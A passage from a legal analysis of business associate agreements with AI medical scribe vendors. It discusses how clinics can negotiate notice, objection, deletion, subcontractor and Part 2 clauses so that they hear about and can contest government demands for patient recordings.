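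The notice also has to reach the right person. Microsoft may deliver notices by email, through its service portal or on a website. In a small practice, the account may still be registered to an office manager who has left. The contract should name an official, such as the privacy officer, and a backup to receive notices.

Vendors that obey a section 3486 subpoena have immunity, which weakens a notice clause in health care fraud cases. But the immunity doesn't seem to stop the clinic from ending the contract, so the vendor could still lose the customer if the contract makes notice a material term.

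When a nondisclosure order applies, the clause can require the vendor to tell the clinic as soon as the order ends. It can also require the vendor to ask the judge for permission to tell one trusted official at the clinic sooner. Microsoft promises "all lawful efforts" to get such orders lifted, but only for data under European privacy law.

Redirection takes a vendor very little effort, since it only has to ask investigators to go to the clinic. Federal guidance already encourages prosecutors to go there, unless the clinic is a suspect. But if a detective phones, the clause can lead to more disclosure, because HIPAA makes the vendor refuse him, while the clinic may give him a suspect's address and treatment dates. A clinic that asks for redirection should first decide how its own staff will answer such calls.

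### Objecting, and who pays

A clause requiring the vendor to object is most useful against an administrative subpoena, because the agency needs a judge to enforce the subpoena. The vendor can object in writing and produce nothing until a court orders it to. For a section 3486 subpoena, the vendor should also petition the court before the deadline, since the Justice Department argues that later objections come too late. To challenge a grand jury subpoena, the vendor has to ask a judge to quash or narrow it.

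The clause also gets around the dispute in the gender-care cases over who may object. If the vendor has promised to file the petition, the clinic does not have to persuade a judge to hear it as an outsider. Wording along these lines would cover the main points:

> If a government body demands patient recordings or transcripts, the vendor will send the clinic a copy of the demand within two business days, unless a law or court order forbids it. The vendor will produce nothing before the demand's deadline. At the clinic's request and expense, the vendor will ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside.

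Microsoft's terms for personal data under European privacy law show that such promises are commercially possible. Microsoft promises to "use all lawful efforts to challenge the order" if it finds a legal defect, and to disclose only the minimum if it still has to comply. It also offers to compensate people when certain disclosures to foreign governments break European law, and lets them claim directly. A patient recorded in Ohio would normally get none of these protections. The BAAs of Microsoft, Abridge and Google Cloud all state that only the parties gain rights, so patients can't enforce them.

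If the contract does not say who pays for responding to a government demand, the vendor has a reason to comply quietly. AWS charges customers for lawyers and staff time when it answers certain subpoenas connected with their use of its service. Abridge charges the clinic by the hour when an HHS request takes more work than its normal customer service covers. In a fair split, the vendor would pay to read the demand and send a written objection, and the clinic would pay for any court case it asks for.

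The clinic also needs a remedy if the vendor breaks these promises. Foley & Lardner has seen scribe contracts with disclaimers so broad that they remove nearly all of the vendor's liability.

### Subcontractors

Vendors phrase HIPAA's requirement for subcontractors differently. Microsoft requires subcontractors to accept the "same or more stringent" terms. Abridge promises to obtain assurances of "substantially similar" terms, which might not include a notice clause that a clinic had negotiated.

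Even a willing vendor may not be able to pass the clinic's terms on to its cloud host. Under its standard agreement, AWS is not bound by extra terms that a customer submits, and it can change the agreement by posting a new version. Google Cloud's customers accept its BAA with a click. A small scribe company therefore can't promise that its host will go to court, but it can promise to forward any notice it receives from the host.

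Accounting for disclosures is harder. Google Cloud states that it cannot readily tell which patients are in the files its customers store, so if it discloses some, the customer has to work out whose they were. A vendor that had since deleted its own copies might be unable to do this, and those patients would then never appear in the clinic's accounting. The clause should require the vendor to keep a list of patient identifiers and dates for each batch it stores.

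Some vendors have clinics agree to a subcontractor's terms. Altera's *TWEHR Note Ambient Listening Specific Terms* (2025) disclose that the software sends PHI to Google Gemini, and clinics that use the software agree to Google's BAA for that data. Altera warns that Google's BAA may allocate risk differently from Altera's own.

The list of companies can also change during the contract. Microsoft used to give six months' notice before a new subprocessor could see customer data. In May 2026 it cut the notice to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI features, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can block the new company for six months after the notice. After that, their remaining option is to end the subscription.

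### Deletion, reuse and storage location

HIPAA's requirement to return or destroy PHI applies only when the contract ends, and only "if feasible". In Abridge's public BAA, the parties agree in advance that, except in limited circumstances, "it will not be feasible" to return or destroy the data. The stated reason is that patients who use the company's app have their own agreements with Abridge, but the clause isn't limited to those patients. A clinic should ask Abridge to remove the clause or limit it to those patients' accounts.

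A deletion clause should set a period for each kind of file, cover backups and subcontractors, and require written confirmation. With that confirmation, a clinic can answer a subpoena for audio by showing when and under what policy the vendor erased it. The clinic must also be able to freeze one patient's file for a legal hold. When the contract ends, the clinic should delete its recordings itself where it can, because Microsoft keeps remaining data for 90 days and then takes up to 90 more to erase it.

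A vendor may de-identify PHI only if the BAA allows it, so a vendor whose BAA doesn't mention de-identification may not do it. HHS advises the parties to state explicitly whether it is allowed. Many vendors, including Abridge, ask for permission in their standard terms. Freed, another scribe company, has no setting for opting out of training and says this is because it trains only on data without patients' identities.

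If the contract bars the vendor from de-identifying patient records, the vendor has no de-identified file to give a detective and a stronger case for insisting on a warrant. The ban should cover "improving the service" as well as "training", because Microsoft counts improvements to quality and reliability as part of providing its products.

Contracts can also add to the information a vendor holds. Microsoft's terms for trials of Dragon Copilot allow it to ask a clinic for evidence that patients consented, which may include a signed form for each person recorded. Those forms would link names to voices, so the clinic should offer to show them instead of sending copies.

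A clause specifying where data is stored does little to keep it from US investigators. Providers covered by the Stored Communications Act must hand over data they control wherever they keep it. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave US law enforcement content belonging to three foreign enterprise customers that kept their data outside the United States. The clause may still be worth having, because it keeps recordings away from courts in countries where neither the clinic nor the vendor does business.

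Abridge's BAA applies Pennsylvania law and requires disputes to be heard in courts in Allegheny, so a California clinic that wanted to enforce a notice clause would have to sue there. Choosing California law instead would help the clinic against the vendor, but it would not bind a prosecutor in another state.

### The promise for addiction treatment programs

If a recording comes from a methadone clinic, the vendor should agree to follow 42 CFR Part 2 and resist improper demands in court, as a qualified service organization does. This promise differs from an ordinary objection clause because federal law already gives the vendor grounds to refuse.

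The promise matters most when a warrant comes with a nondisclosure order. The vendor can't warn the clinic, and the judge may not know that the files come from an addiction program. Only the vendor can then tell the judge, and only if it knows which of its customers are Part 2 programs. The clinic should tell the vendor in writing that it is one when the contract starts, and the vendor should mark the account so that whoever opens a demand sees this.

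### What a small practice can obtain

A large health system can often negotiate with a scribe vendor, as the differing retention periods for Abridge recordings suggest. A doctor who signs up for Abridge online accepts the published terms, which include the clause "You may not amend or modify these Terms under any circumstances." Freed says that hundreds of health systems use its standard BAA and that it "rarely requires edits" (Freed). Customers may be satisfied with the wording, or they may not have asked for changes that matter only when a subpoena arrives.

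Some companies make the same promises to every customer, large or small. Microsoft's addendum, for example, extends its promises on redirection and notice to small customers. A solo therapist who cannot change a contract can still compare published terms before choosing a product. She should also ask each vendor by email whether it would tell her about a subpoena, and keep the answer.

If a small practice can get only one change to the contract, it should probably ask for notice of government demands for records. It may be unable to afford a court case even if the vendor agrees to file one. But once it knows about a demand, it can tell the patient, who may find help elsewhere, as the New York patients did from civil rights groups.

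Small practices would benefit more from model terms than from advice to negotiate. HHS's sample predates ambient scribes and leaves the parties to decide how to handle government demands. Foley & Lardner lists terms that a scribe contract should contain, including ownership of recordings, retention, audit rights and breach notices, but the list omits notice of subpoenas. No medical association appears to have published a model clause on government demands. The Part 2 rules have long contained a promise to resist in court, so a regulator can write such a clause. HHS could add an optional notice clause to its sample without changing any regulation.

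### Vendors' objections

Vendors can fairly object to the cost of hiring a lawyer for each subpoena, particularly when they serve hundreds of clinics that each pay a small monthly fee. But forwarding a subpoena to the clinic costs little, and the clinic can pay for litigation. Vendors may also receive few demands, judging by Microsoft's figures for enterprise accounts.

A vendor may also fear legal penalties for resisting a demand for records. Federal law makes it a crime to willfully obstruct the communication of records to investigators of health care offenses. A contract should therefore rely on written objections and court filings, never on stalling or hiding files. Microsoft's European terms address this fear by not requiring the company to take any step that would bring a civil or criminal penalty, such as contempt.

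Some vendors will answer that they need uniform terms because staff cannot check a different contract each time a subpoena arrives. That is a good reason to refuse a different notice period for each customer, and also to put one notice clause in the standard contract, as Microsoft and AWS have done.

The hardest objection to notifying the clinic is that the clinic may itself be under investigation, and notice could lead a dishonest doctor to destroy evidence or coach staff. A nondisclosure order can often prevent that, but prosecutors may have no clear way to get one for a grand jury subpoena to a vendor the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover. A contract could let the vendor delay notice for five business days if prosecutors state in writing that they are asking a judge for an order. The vendor would produce nothing during the delay, and would tell the clinic if the judge refused or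 the five days passed without an order.
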